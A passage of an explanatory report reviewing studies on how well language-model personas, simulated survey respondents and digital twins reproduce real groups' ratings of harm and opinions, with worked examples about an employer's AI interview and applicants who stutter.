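The persona exaggerated a real difference by about half for Black people, and it produced a difference for women that hardly exists in reality. The result for women counts against the expectation, based on Wang and colleagues' annotation tasks, that a persona adds little where real groups barely differ.

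The persona for Black people raised the ratings, which was the right direction, but made them less accurate because the post-trained models already tended to rate comments as more offensive than people did. Across models and personas, the correlation between the increase in the rating and the change in similarity to people's ratings was −0.93.

For politeness, by contrast, the models gave emails much lower ratings than people did, and most personas improved similarity by raising those ratings. But only 5 of 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differs from the average. Asian raters, for example, found the emails slightly less polite than the average rater did, but the persona for Asian people made the model rate them as more polite. A developer who saw only the improved similarity would wrongly conclude that the persona had captured the group's view.

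By contrast, persona prompts improved 10 of the 11 base models, and the average effect was positive for every group, which suggests that the problem arises in post-training. Base models still aren't the better choice, because their similarity without personas was 0.077 lower than that of the post-trained models, and personas raised it by only 0.014 on average.

The result held up under several checks. Larger models were no more responsive to personas than smaller ones. The mock-interview format, which had reduced stereotyping in the study by Lutz and colleagues, made the effect negative for all 16 groups in post-trained models. However, the data are limited. For many texts, only one Black or Asian person had given a rating, and the loss for Black women on offensiveness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.051 to 0.132. The researchers also had to exclude non-binary people, Hispanic people and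 people who had not finished high school because there were too few of them, so the study doesn't show whether personas help or hurt for those groups.

### Stereotypes about groups

A model can also misjudge harm because it associates a group with worse traits than people do. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (ICML 2026), Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 groups that combine several identities. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively.

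The researchers measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance. They compared it with the distance between people's own ratings of different traits, which was about 0.32. The average distance between people and models was 1.5 to 2 times that.

They also introduced the Fidelity Parity Ratio, which measures whether a model matches people's ratings equally well for different groups. In a simplified, invented example, the distance between model and people is 0.3 for ratings of non-disabled people and 0.5 for ratings of disabled people. Dividing the smaller distance by the larger gives 0.6, where 1 would mean an equally close match for both groups. Arif Khan and colleagues set the threshold at four-fifths, or 0.8, which also appears in American guidelines on hiring discrimination. All five models scored below 0.8 for disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status.

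A ratio like this measures how evenly a model's errors are spread across groups, not how large they are. In the simplified version, a model that is badly wrong about every group, with distances of 2 and 2, scores a perfect 1, while a model that is nearly right about every group, with distances of 0.05 and 0.1, fails with 0.5. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the distances.

This study measured stereotypes, so its results are weak evidence of how members of a group judge harm. Most people who rate disabled people on a trait are describing a group they don't belong to. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the public's prejudices accurately, which could help predict how recruiters will treat an applicant who stutters, but not how she will feel about it. People may also have toned down their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would explain part of the gap between their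 ratings and the model's. Still, a model that describes disabled people more negatively than the public does is a doubtful choice for simulating a disabled person.

### Studies that found little difference between groups

Xu and colleagues also had four post-trained models rate material as members of particular groups, using five datasets that included DICES and the same offensiveness and politeness ratings as Occhipinti and colleagues. They found no general gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups, though there were a few exceptions, such as people without a high school diploma in the politeness ratings. The largest dataset had 17,172 people's ratings of 107,620 social media comments and recorded whether raters were LGBTQ, so this evidence is broader than most studies offer.

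The errors were similar across groups but large. The researchers compared them with a baseline that gives every text the average rating of its dataset. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the simulated raters had larger errors than this baseline. The best model, Llama 3.3, had smaller errors than the baseline on three datasets. The difference was clearest on DICES, where its error was 0.49 points on the three-point scale, compared with 0.83 for the baseline.

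All four models did worse than the average did on the dataset that depends most on personal experience. Xu and colleagues had 589 people judge how well doctors communicated in excerpts from real consultations about prostate cancer. The dataset includes the raters' age, race and trust in doctors, and the researchers describe the judgments as highly personal. An employer would want similar ratings from applicants who have been through an AI interview.

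Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that researchers who label data with models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. They had three models, without personas, label texts from four datasets as toxic, offensive or polite, and checked how often the labels matched each human rater's. The probability that a model agreed with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The direction also varied, as the models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness but more with non-White raters on one of the toxicity datasets. How much raters disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the raters' gender, race or education did.

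### Estimating a group's average

Amin and colleagues go further and argue that a model can be a better source than a few members of the group. They asked the model to estimate what percentage of women would call a comment toxic, rather than to play a woman and rate the comment herself. The correct answer came from women's own ratings. Each of the 120 comments had been rated by about 55 women, about as many men, and about 15 non-binary people.

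The argument is statistical. If one averages *k* estimates, the expected squared error is

Error = *b*² + *cV* + (1 − *c*)*V*/*k*

Here *b* is the bias (how far off the estimates are on average), *V* is how much individual estimates vary, and *c* is the correlation between their errors. A random sample of women giving their own opinions has no bias and, ideally, no correlated errors, so its error is *V*/*k*. But *V* is large because each woman can only say yes or no. A model gives nearly the same estimate every time, so its error is almost entirely bias, and running it again doesn't help.

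Suppose 70% of women would call a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's answer counts as either 0% or 100%, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The average of five women's answers has an expected squared error of 0.21/5 = 0.042. A model that estimates 50% is off by 20 percentage points, so its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, slightly lower than that of the five women.

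In the experiment, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the combined ratings of three to five women. Models were also better than individual people at guessing what percentage of a group would object; the people tended to guess too low. As the example shows, matching five women is a modest result, but it is useful to a team that could recruit only three people from a group anyway. By using the model instead, the team loses anything those three people would have said beyond a rating.

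The advantage shrinks for the groups that matter most here. On DICES, the models' errors generally grew as groups became rarer. They also grew for all 16 models as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latina women. But for many models, the error did not rise when the target narrowed from Generation Z in general to Generation Z men with no more than a high school education.

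The clearest error involved a comment that called men trash. A model reasoned that non-binary people were not the comment's target and estimated that 42% of non-binary raters would find it toxic, but 89% did. Amin and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning often led to this kind of error, because the model began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

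A model can also estimate a group's average rating well without knowing anything specific about the group, since comments that offend nearly everyone will offend its members too. To test for more specific knowledge, the researchers asked whether models could predict which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. The correlation between predicted and real differences was 0.31 when people from the groups made the predictions and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the models, although GPT-5.1 with less reasoning did about as well as people. On differences between women and men, people and the best models were about equal. A harm assessment depends on predicting these differences, because harms that everyone recognizes can be found without simulating a particular group.

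### What explains the conflict

Much of the conflict disappears when one compares what each study asked the model to do.

| Study | What the model did | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Rated texts with and without a persona | Distance from the group's spread of ratings | Personas made the match worse for several groups, especially Black women |
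| Xu and colleagues | Rated texts with a persona | Average error for each group | Little general gap, but large errors |
| Brown and colleagues | Rated texts without a persona | Exact agreement with individual raters | Small gaps in varying directions |
| Amin and colleagues | Estimated what share of a group would object | Error in the group's average | As good as three to five women; worse for rarer groups |

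Brown and colleagues used no personas, so their results bear only on whether models lean toward some groups by default, not on whether persona prompts work. On the two datasets they share with Occhipinti and colleagues, both studies found a lean toward White raters but disagreed about its size. Exact agreement is a crude measure, because a model that answers 4 when a person answered 5 counts as just as wrong as one that answers 1. Brown and colleagues also merged everyone who isn't White into one group. Black raters' offensiveness ratings were well above the average and Asian raters' were almost exactly on it, so merging them hides part of the difference.

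The results of Xu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those on persona prompts, because the two studies share two datasets and used similar Llama models. The results may differ partly because the published comparison is between groups, not between ratings with and without a persona. The measure probably matters too. Even the best model's offensiveness ratings were off by 0.78 points for the average individual, mostly because individuals differ, and an error that large makes an effect of a third of a point or less easy to miss. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that the right way to validate a simulation depends on whether one needs an average, a spread of answers or one person's answer.

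A group's average rating is unreliable when the group has few raters and they agree little. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of *n* ratings is *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Taking the agreement of 0.24 in DICES as *r*, the average of all 123 raters has a reliability of 0.97, but an average of three raters has only 0.49, so about half of its variation is noise. Even a model that predicted the group's true average exactly would look inaccurate, and noise could easily hide a real difference between two groups that small.

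On balance, this evidence is against using persona prompts to judge harm for minority groups, at least with post-trained models. Asking a model for a group's average rating is more promising, and Amin and colleagues recommend checking it regularly against people. But researchers didn't identify any of the ratings in these comparisons as coming from disabled people, so an employer can't tell from them how well either method would work for applicants who stutter.

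### Rating whole scenarios

Comments and emails are short, but a harm assessment has to rate events such as the loss of a job. The 2026 study *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* used stories of about 340 words. In a 2024 study, the same team had GPT-4 write stories, set about five years in the future, about harms from AI in the media. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if a policy against the harm were in force, and people rated both versions. In the 2026 study, a model did the rating instead.

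The researchers used most of the 234 rated stories to refine the model's instructions. These ratings were unreliable because agreement between people was only 0.07. By the formula above, an average of six or seven such ratings has a reliability of about 0.33. The researchers therefore collected a more reliable test set of 18 stories about political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. In this set, 109 Americans rated six stories each, which gives about 36 ratings per story. If agreement was equally low, the average of those ratings has a reliability of about 0.73.

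On the test set, ratings from OpenAI's model o3-mini correlated with people's ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. That is a good result given how little people agreed with each other. With only 18 stories, however, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the model's scores are as high or low as people's. Two Claude models gave consistently lower scores than o3-mini, though the three hardly differed in their estimates of how much a policy would help. A developer could use such a model to rank harms or compare remedies, but a severity of 4 out of 5 from the model may not be the score people would give.

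The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups in how they rated the stories, and the model didn't match any group significantly better than another. Half of the participants were White, but only 12% were Black, or about 13 people, which works out to four ratings per story. By the same formula, an average of four ratings has a reliability of about 0.23, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

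The researchers may also have compared the wrong groups. One of the harms was unemployment, but they compared participants by gender, race and age, not by whether they had ever lost a job. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, argues that demographic categories are a poor substitute for experience. It cites a study in which people with direct experience of a subject were more accurate than paid crowdworkers. An employer who wants to know how bad it is to mask a disability throughout an interview would need to check the model against people who have done it, and a sample balanced by race, gender and age might include only a few of them.

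## Surveys: do simulated groups answer like real ones

Suppose a group makes up 5% of a population, and a simulation misstates its answer to a yes-or-no question by 30 percentage points. The overall figure then moves by only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so an employer who checked the overall figure against a real poll would probably notice nothing. With several groups, the calculation is:

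Overall error = Σ *w*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population and *e*ᵢ is the error in its simulated answer, positive if the answer is too high. Errors of opposite sign cancel, so a simulation that is 10 points too high for men and 10 points too low for women can match the overall figure almost exactly.

Reports from Verasight contain examples of both problems. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains if synthetic samples do badly. In June 2025, it polled 1,500 American adults, then had language models answer two of the questions using the same people's demographic and political details. According to the results quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. It reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump, and 30 points for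 one smaller group. The 30-point figure needs caution because the poll's own estimates for small groups are imprecise. A group that made up 1% of the sample would have 15 members and a margin of error of about 25 points.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS and shows how errors for different groups can partly cancel out in the overall result. The overall error was 6.6 points, compared with 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The overall error would have been at least 10.4 if all three groups had erred in the same direction on every question. The model pulled every group toward an even split, so where the two parties were on opposite sides of 50%, its estimates were too low for one and too high for the other. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 hardly changed the overall error, because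 a bigger sample reduces only random error.

A good overall match is therefore weak evidence about small groups, and researchers often don't check those groups separately. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups and found that 29% reached a positive conclusion. Of the papers that listed the groups they compared, fewer than half included marginalized ones.

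### Losing to the survey average

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers for demographic groups with the results of ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. With persona prompts, the models answered as people of a particular sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment status. These answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

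The average is harder to beat than it sounds because, on many questions, groups differ much less from each other than people within a group do, so the average is seldom far from any group's answer. To do better, a persona has to match both the general level of the answers and the group's difference from it. In the invented example below, 40% of all applicants call a recorded interview unfair, compared with 46% of applicants without a degree.

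| Method | All applicants | Applicants without a degree | Error for applicants without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 40% | 46% | |
| Survey average for everyone | 40% | 40% | 6 points |
| Simulation with the right level and half the real difference | 40% | 43% | 3 points |
| Simulation with the right level and 2.5 times the real difference | 40% | 55% | 9 points |
| Simulation 10 points too low, with half the real difference | 30% | 33% | 13 points |

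A model's personas can do worse than the average only if the model misjudges the general level, gets the direction of some differences wrong, or makes some of them at least twice as large as they are. Understating differences therefore can't explain Ratto's result by itself. Ratto reports that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, which suggests that errors in the differences contributed to the result, though errors in the general level may have too.

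An employer about to introduce an AI interview has no existing survey average to use, but it wouldn't need a large survey to compete with a simulation. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. The answer of one randomly chosen person was closer to the true average than the synthetic data in 47.5% of cases, and the average of two people was closer in 60.8%. The models did worse here than in Amin and colleagues' study, where one estimate matched the ratings of three to five women, but those models estimated a group's view instead of answering as its members, and the task may also have been easier.

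More seriously, the average contains no information about groups. An employer who assumed that applicants who stutter feel the same as everyone else would make a fairly small error on most questions but a large one on the few where these applicants' experience is different, and those few matter most for anticipating harm. Ratto's result is a good reason to distrust persona answers, but not a reason to use the average instead.

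### Easier and harder baselines

How good a simulation looks depends on what it has to beat. *SimBench* has an easy baseline. It combines 20 datasets, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas and economic choices, and 45 models predicted how a group's answers to each question would be distributed. The score is:

Score = 100 × (1 − distance from prediction to real answers / distance from even split to real answers)

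The distance is the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to match the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that is no better than splitting the answers evenly among the options scores 0.

Suppose 60% of a group agree with a statement, 25% are neutral and 15% disagree. An even split puts 26.7% of the answers in the wrong place. A model that predicts 45%, 30% and 25% misplaces 15%, so it scores about 44. If the average for the whole survey is 50%, 30% and 20%, giving the group that average misplaces only 10% and scores 62.5. The model looks respectable next to guessing but still loses to the survey average. (The benchmark itself divides by the average distance for each dataset, which keeps the score stable when a group's real answers are almost evenly split.)

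Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, so current ones would probably score higher, although extra reasoning before answering did not help. Instruction-tuned models had an advantage because they described the whole distribution of answers at once, which earlier research found more accurate than playing respondents one at a time.

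Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, set a harder test. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models a real respondent's details and had them predict that person's answer. The data came from the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about topics like social trust and confidence in institutions, and from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They compared the predictions with a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among other real people with the same details.

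Even a perfect method would often be wrong at this task, because people with the same details give different answers. An accuracy of 50% is therefore hard to judge without knowing the table's accuracy. On the American questions, the models at best tied with the table, even though the details included party and political views. On the questions about values, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Giving partial credit for near misses did not remove the gap.

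This test is stricter than a harm assessment requires, because an employer needs to know how a group will respond, not how one member will. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well. But in their results, a persona added nothing to the answers that real people with the same details had already given.

In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a statistical baseline also did about as well as the best language model. In spring 2020, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their performance. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these respondents and scored the simulated answers on six properties, including how answers to different questions correlate. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, which reproduces the distribution of answers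 to each question and the correlations between them using data from other respondents, scored 0.82. The 100 respondents' real answers scored 0.89.

A simple classifier could tell simulated questionnaires from real ones almost perfectly, despite the seemingly small gap between 0.81 and 0.89. This may be partly because simulated respondents used less of the scale. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for people. An applicant who is delighted with the flexible timing of a recorded interview and furious about its time limit would be hard to find in data like these.

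### Differences in access that disappear

Ratto's most worrying finding for harm anticipation is that, on specific questions, the models erased differences between groups in people's experiences, including their access to services. At the same time, the models sharpened differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

A difference in access to a service is often an allocative or quality-of-service harm in itself, or the first sign of one. Suppose 22% of applicants who stutter, but only 4% of other applicants, couldn't finish a recorded interview. If a simulation puts the figures at 6% and 5%, the employer will conclude that the interview works about equally well for both groups. A 16-point error on a question about immigration would not hide anyone's exclusion from a job.

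Questions about access may be especially difficult for a model because they ask what happened to someone. A model can often infer a group's opinion from public debate, where party and class positions are familiar. To estimate how often a government office turns people away, or how often a form times out, it needs accounts from those people that also identify their group, and such text is scarce. In a Korean study cited in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), simulated interview participants partly reproduced people's opinions but not their personal experiences, which fits this explanation.

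The sharpened differences can also misdirect research. An employer who sees a large simulated gap between men and women, and none between people with and without a speech disability, might spend a limited research budget on the wrong comparison.

### Which groups have the largest errors

Across all questions, Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education or lower incomes, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities. Other studies suggest that error does not simply rise with disadvantage.

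In September 2026, Pew Research Center tested whether AI-generated data from digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Black adults and Republicans. Black Americans are marginalized by most definitions, but Republicans make up a large part of the electorate and controlled the presidency when Pew published the report, so the especially large errors were not limited to marginalized groups. In *SimBench*, too, the models had the most trouble with religious and ideological groups.

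Errors may grow as a group's opinions get further from those a model expresses by default. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite research in which GPT-3.5 mostly reflected the views of liberal, college-educated Americans. This would explain the larger errors for Republicans and people with little education. It explains the larger errors for Black adults less well, because most of them vote Democratic, unless those errors come from stereotypes about them or from topics on which they differ from White liberals.

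Any ranking of how well a model represents different groups may partly reflect the measure used. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 39 models and found that their answers tended toward an even split among the options. How well a model appeared to match a group then depended on how varied the group's own answers were, regardless of the model's training. If one group splits 50/50 on a question and another splits 90/10, a model that always answers 50/50 seems to represent the first group perfectly and the second badly, even though its answers aren't based on information about either group. Many current models instead give the same answer for nearly everyone they simulate, which would make them seem to better represent groups whose members mostly agree.

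Sample size can also distort the ranking, because random variation inflates the measured error for small groups, as it does with the calibration errors discussed earlier. This could explain some of the extra error for minorities, but not the extra error for Republicans.

Personas don't make every model worse at simulating disadvantaged groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared two small models with American respondents to the World Values Survey. For the 45 respondents with the least education, adding a persona raised the similarity between simulated and real answers from 0.33 to 0.36 with one model and from 0.34 to 0.36 with the other. For people with a middle level of education, it made no difference with the first model and a small difference with the second. Forty-five people are too few to outweigh the evidence from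 ten surveys.

The evidence is reason to be especially cautious about simulating poor people, people with little education, people out of work and ethnic minorities, because Ratto's result for them covers many topics and recent models. But it doesn't show that the most disadvantaged groups always have the largest errors. A developer can't assume that a simulation is safe to use for a group because the group is large or powerful, or that its results for every small group are worthless.

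### Are group differences exaggerated or compressed?

A developer will wrongly predict harms to particular groups if the simulated groups differ from each other more than real groups do, and will miss real harms if they differ less. The studies disagree about which happens.

| Study | Questions | Simulated differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng | American attitudes; values in 63 countries | Two to four times too large |
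| Pew | American opinion polls | Generally too large |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, discussed earlier | Economic opinions | About twice the real size with post-trained models, about 70% with base models |
| Ratto | Seven topics in the United States and Canada | Too large or too small, depending on the topic |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Attitudes and performance at work | About the right size |
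| Verasight's test of digital twins | American opinion polls, by party | Too small |

Some of the disagreement is about words, because a simulation can understate the variety within each group and still exaggerate the differences between groups. A chapter of the Pew report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. If nearly all simulated Democrats say yes and nearly all simulated Republicans say no, but real opinion within each party is more mixed, the simulation makes both errors.

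The two faults also become entangled in a common measure, the share of variation in answers that group membership explains:

Share explained = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size, using a five-point scale.

| | Average in group A | Average in group B | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | Share explained |
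|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.7% |
| Simulation | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10% |

The simulation halves the gap between the groups, but group membership explains almost four times as much of the variation as it does among real respondents, because simulated members of the same group hardly differ from one another. A researcher could therefore correctly report that the simulation compresses group differences, based on the gap, or that it exaggerates them, based on the share of variation explained.

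Chen, Zhu and Zheng's most striking result is that a person's politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. For the share to rise that much, differences between groups have to become about 11 or 12 times larger relative to the spread within them. Even if the gaps were four times too large, the top of the range they report, the spread within groups would have to shrink to about a third of its real size. So flattening may well have produced part of this result. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also used Cramér's *V*, which doesn't depend on how the answers are numbered, but it also rises when members of a group all answer alike.

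The gaps between the models' simulated groups were two to four times too large, so the formula does not fully explain the exaggeration. A team relying on the models would have chosen the wrong group in half of the American cases and up to 72% of the cross-cultural ones. These error rates should be compared with chance, which depends on the number of groups: a random choice is wrong half the time with two groups and three-quarters of the time with four. The models failed more clearly in up to 41% of the cross-cultural cases, where they produced a difference between groups that real people did not show.

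The choice of model matters, but using a larger one does not prevent stereotyping. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters. Ratto found that different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. A developer can therefore compare models as a quick check for distortion. If two models disagree about how a group differs from others, at least one must be wrong, although models that agree may only share a stereotype.

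#### Topics and kinds of question

Topic explains another part of the conflict. Ratto found both exaggeration and compression with the same models and the same kind of prompt, so neither can be a fixed property of language models. Models plausibly exaggerate group differences where public debate links an identity to a position, as with party and trust in institutions, and compress them where they come from something that people outside the group seldom write about. Ratto's results on access to services fit this explanation, but the sharper differences by sex and education suggest that the two kinds of topic don't separate neatly. Verasight's digital twins don't fit it, because they understated differences between parties, which are widely debated in public. Most likely, something in how that system produces its answers pulled all groups toward 50/50.

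Work surveys may be an intermediate case. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail in a respondent's profile at a time. Switching the person between manager and non-manager moved the simulated answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the two groups. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06, so the models did not produce a large false difference between men and women.

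These figures are less reassuring than they look. The real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees includes the effects of age, experience and much else, while the change to the profile altered only the role. If age explains part of the real difference, for example, a model that shifts its answers by the full amount when only the role changes is overreacting to the label. The real differences are also uncertain, because 81% of the group comparisons had too few people to detect a small effect reliably.

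Researchers often validate a simulation by checking whether it reproduces known relationships between demographic traits and answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out that a model can pass this check by answering from the group label alone. A simulation in which every older worker distrusts AI and every younger one trusts it would correctly show that distrust rises with age, but it would miss the older workers who trust AI and the younger ones who distrust it.

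The form of the question also matters. Nearly all the studies above used closed questions, where a persona only has to shift the choice among given answers. *DOCKET* (2026) examined an open task, the comments that Americans send to government agencies about proposed regulations. By law, anyone can comment, and agencies must answer the significant points. Real groups raised different concerns, and no single group raised them all. Telling a model which group to speak for barely changed the concerns it raised. The models also spread their points almost evenly over a proposal's provisions, while people concentrated on a few. The models agreed most with government and industry.

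*DOCKET* suggests that the formal language of these comments may be responsible, because government and industry also write that way, and that a model may have seen more realistic answers from other groups in survey-like settings. The result matters for harm anticipation because that task is mostly open-ended, and a persona that changes a model's choice between "fair" and "unfair" may not change which harms it lists. An employer could easily test this by asking the model twice for a list of problems with the interview, once as an applicant and once as an applicant who stutters, and counting how many items differ. A small difference would suggest that the persona adds little, but a large one would not show that the new items are real problems.

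### What opinion surveys can show about harm

Surveys are the best-tested use of simulated people, mainly because researchers have so many real survey answers to compare with the simulated ones. But a model that does well on surveys may still be unable to foresee harm. An opinion survey can show whether a group distrusts a technology, objects to a particular use of it or would refuse to take part. That is useful to an employer, since people who distrust AI interviews may never apply, and a hiring system that deters a group from applying harms that group even though it never scores them.

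Attitudes are a poor guide to harms that people don't notice. If a program wrongly rejects an applicant's CV, she may believe she lost to a stronger candidate and report that the process was fair. A simulation that matched her answer perfectly would repeat her mistake. To find the error, the employer would need to compare the program's decisions with the applicants' qualifications.

Closed questions also limit which harms people can report, because the survey's writers have to think of a harm before they can list it as an option. Simulated respondents narrow the list further. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared 2,000 American adults with matching synthetic respondents on questions submitted by outside researchers. On questions that allowed several answers, the model almost never chose some options that more than 5% of people had picked. If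 one of those options were "I had to hide a disability", the simulated survey would suggest that hardly anyone had to. In Verasight's 2025 poll, the models also almost never answered "don't know", though about 3% of people did. People who can't tell whether a system has treated them unfairly may need an explanation or a way to appeal, and a simulation that leaves them out would miss that need.

Some developers will want to use simulated answers to work out how one harm leads to another, such as whether an unfair interview lowers an employee's commitment and later her performance. The Lithuanian data suggest that this can mislead. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found significant indirect effects in the simulated answers on four of seven such paths where the real answers showed none. A statistical model trained on simulated employees also predicted real people's answers less accurately than using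 the average real answer for everyone. The simulated answers were too coherent, as though everyone's attitudes followed from a theory of how attitudes work.

The studies also cover only the groups that surveys record. Ratto's six categories don't include disability, and neither do the details Chen, Zhu and Zheng gave their models. *SimBench* tested groups defined by one trait at a time, because groups defined by two or more had too few members to compare reliably. A Black woman who stutters therefore appears in this evidence only as part of larger groups, if at all.

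An employer could learn more from surveys that ask people what has happened to them. If a real survey has asked disabled people whether they had trouble completing a job application, the employer can put the same questions to a simulation and check whether it reproduces the known gap between disabled and other applicants. A correct answer might only mean that the model was trained on the published results. But if the simulation misses the known gap, then a prediction of no gap for the new interview is no evidence that applicants who stutter will be able to finish it.

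## Do fuller profiles and digital twins help

Most simulated respondents in these surveys had only a few labels, such as age, sex, race and education. A defender of simulation can fairly reply that nobody could predict a person's answers from so little. An applicant who stutters also has a work history, a temperament and opinions about employers, and a model given these details might produce answers closer to hers.

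Digital twins are the fullest attempt to supply that information. A researcher collects it from a real person, usually through a long interview or hundreds of survey questions, and puts the whole transcript or list of answers in the prompt. The researcher then instructs the model to answer a new question as that person would. The researcher can also ask the person the same question and compare the two answers, which isn't possible with an invented persona.

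### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built digital twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. Participants and their twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games and took part in five experiments.

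People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants did everything again two weeks later. The main measure of success takes this into account:

Normalized accuracy = share of the person's answers that the twin gets right / share of her own answers that she repeats

On the General Social Survey, the twins matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people repeated 81.25% of their own, which gives a score of about 0.85 (68.85 / 81.25). The twins still got almost a third of the answers wrong. The score is also lenient toward twins of people whose answers vary. If someone repeats only 60% of her answers, a twin that is right 51% of the time scores 0.85. Twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14.

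Park and colleagues also reported that interviews narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups, by race and by ideology. They revised the paper in 2026, using the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and giving some twins the person's survey answers as well as the interview. In a check on 200 participants, these twins matched the person's own answers 73% of the time, compared with 61% for twins given only demographic labels and 80% for the people themselves two weeks later. The table shows the gaps in the revised version, in percentage points.

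| Groups compared by | Gap with labels only | Gap with interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The favorable result for race did not appear in the revision. Twins built from interviews alone had a racial gap 1.8 points larger than label-only twins did, and none of the other types differed significantly from the label-only twins. The comparison did not include disability.

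The extra information also reduced flattening. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the real one with labels only and 87% with interviews and surveys. But fuller profiles did not help in the economic games, where participants had real money at stake. None of the twins predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves but not how they act under particular incentives. An employer should therefore be careful about using a twin to predict what an applicant will do, such as whether she will disclose her stutter or abandon the interview halfway.

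### A harder test

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics including privacy, misinformation and hiring algorithms. The 1,784 participants had earlier spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave all these answers to GPT-4.1, which played the participants' twins.

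Accuracy in this study is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. An answer one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
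| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.75 is much less impressive given that random answers score 0.63. Adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic details improved accuracy very little, and the difference was not significant. An earlier test of twins from the same dataset reported an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of people's own consistency, but it did not include twins with only demographic details, so it could not show how little the personal information contributed.

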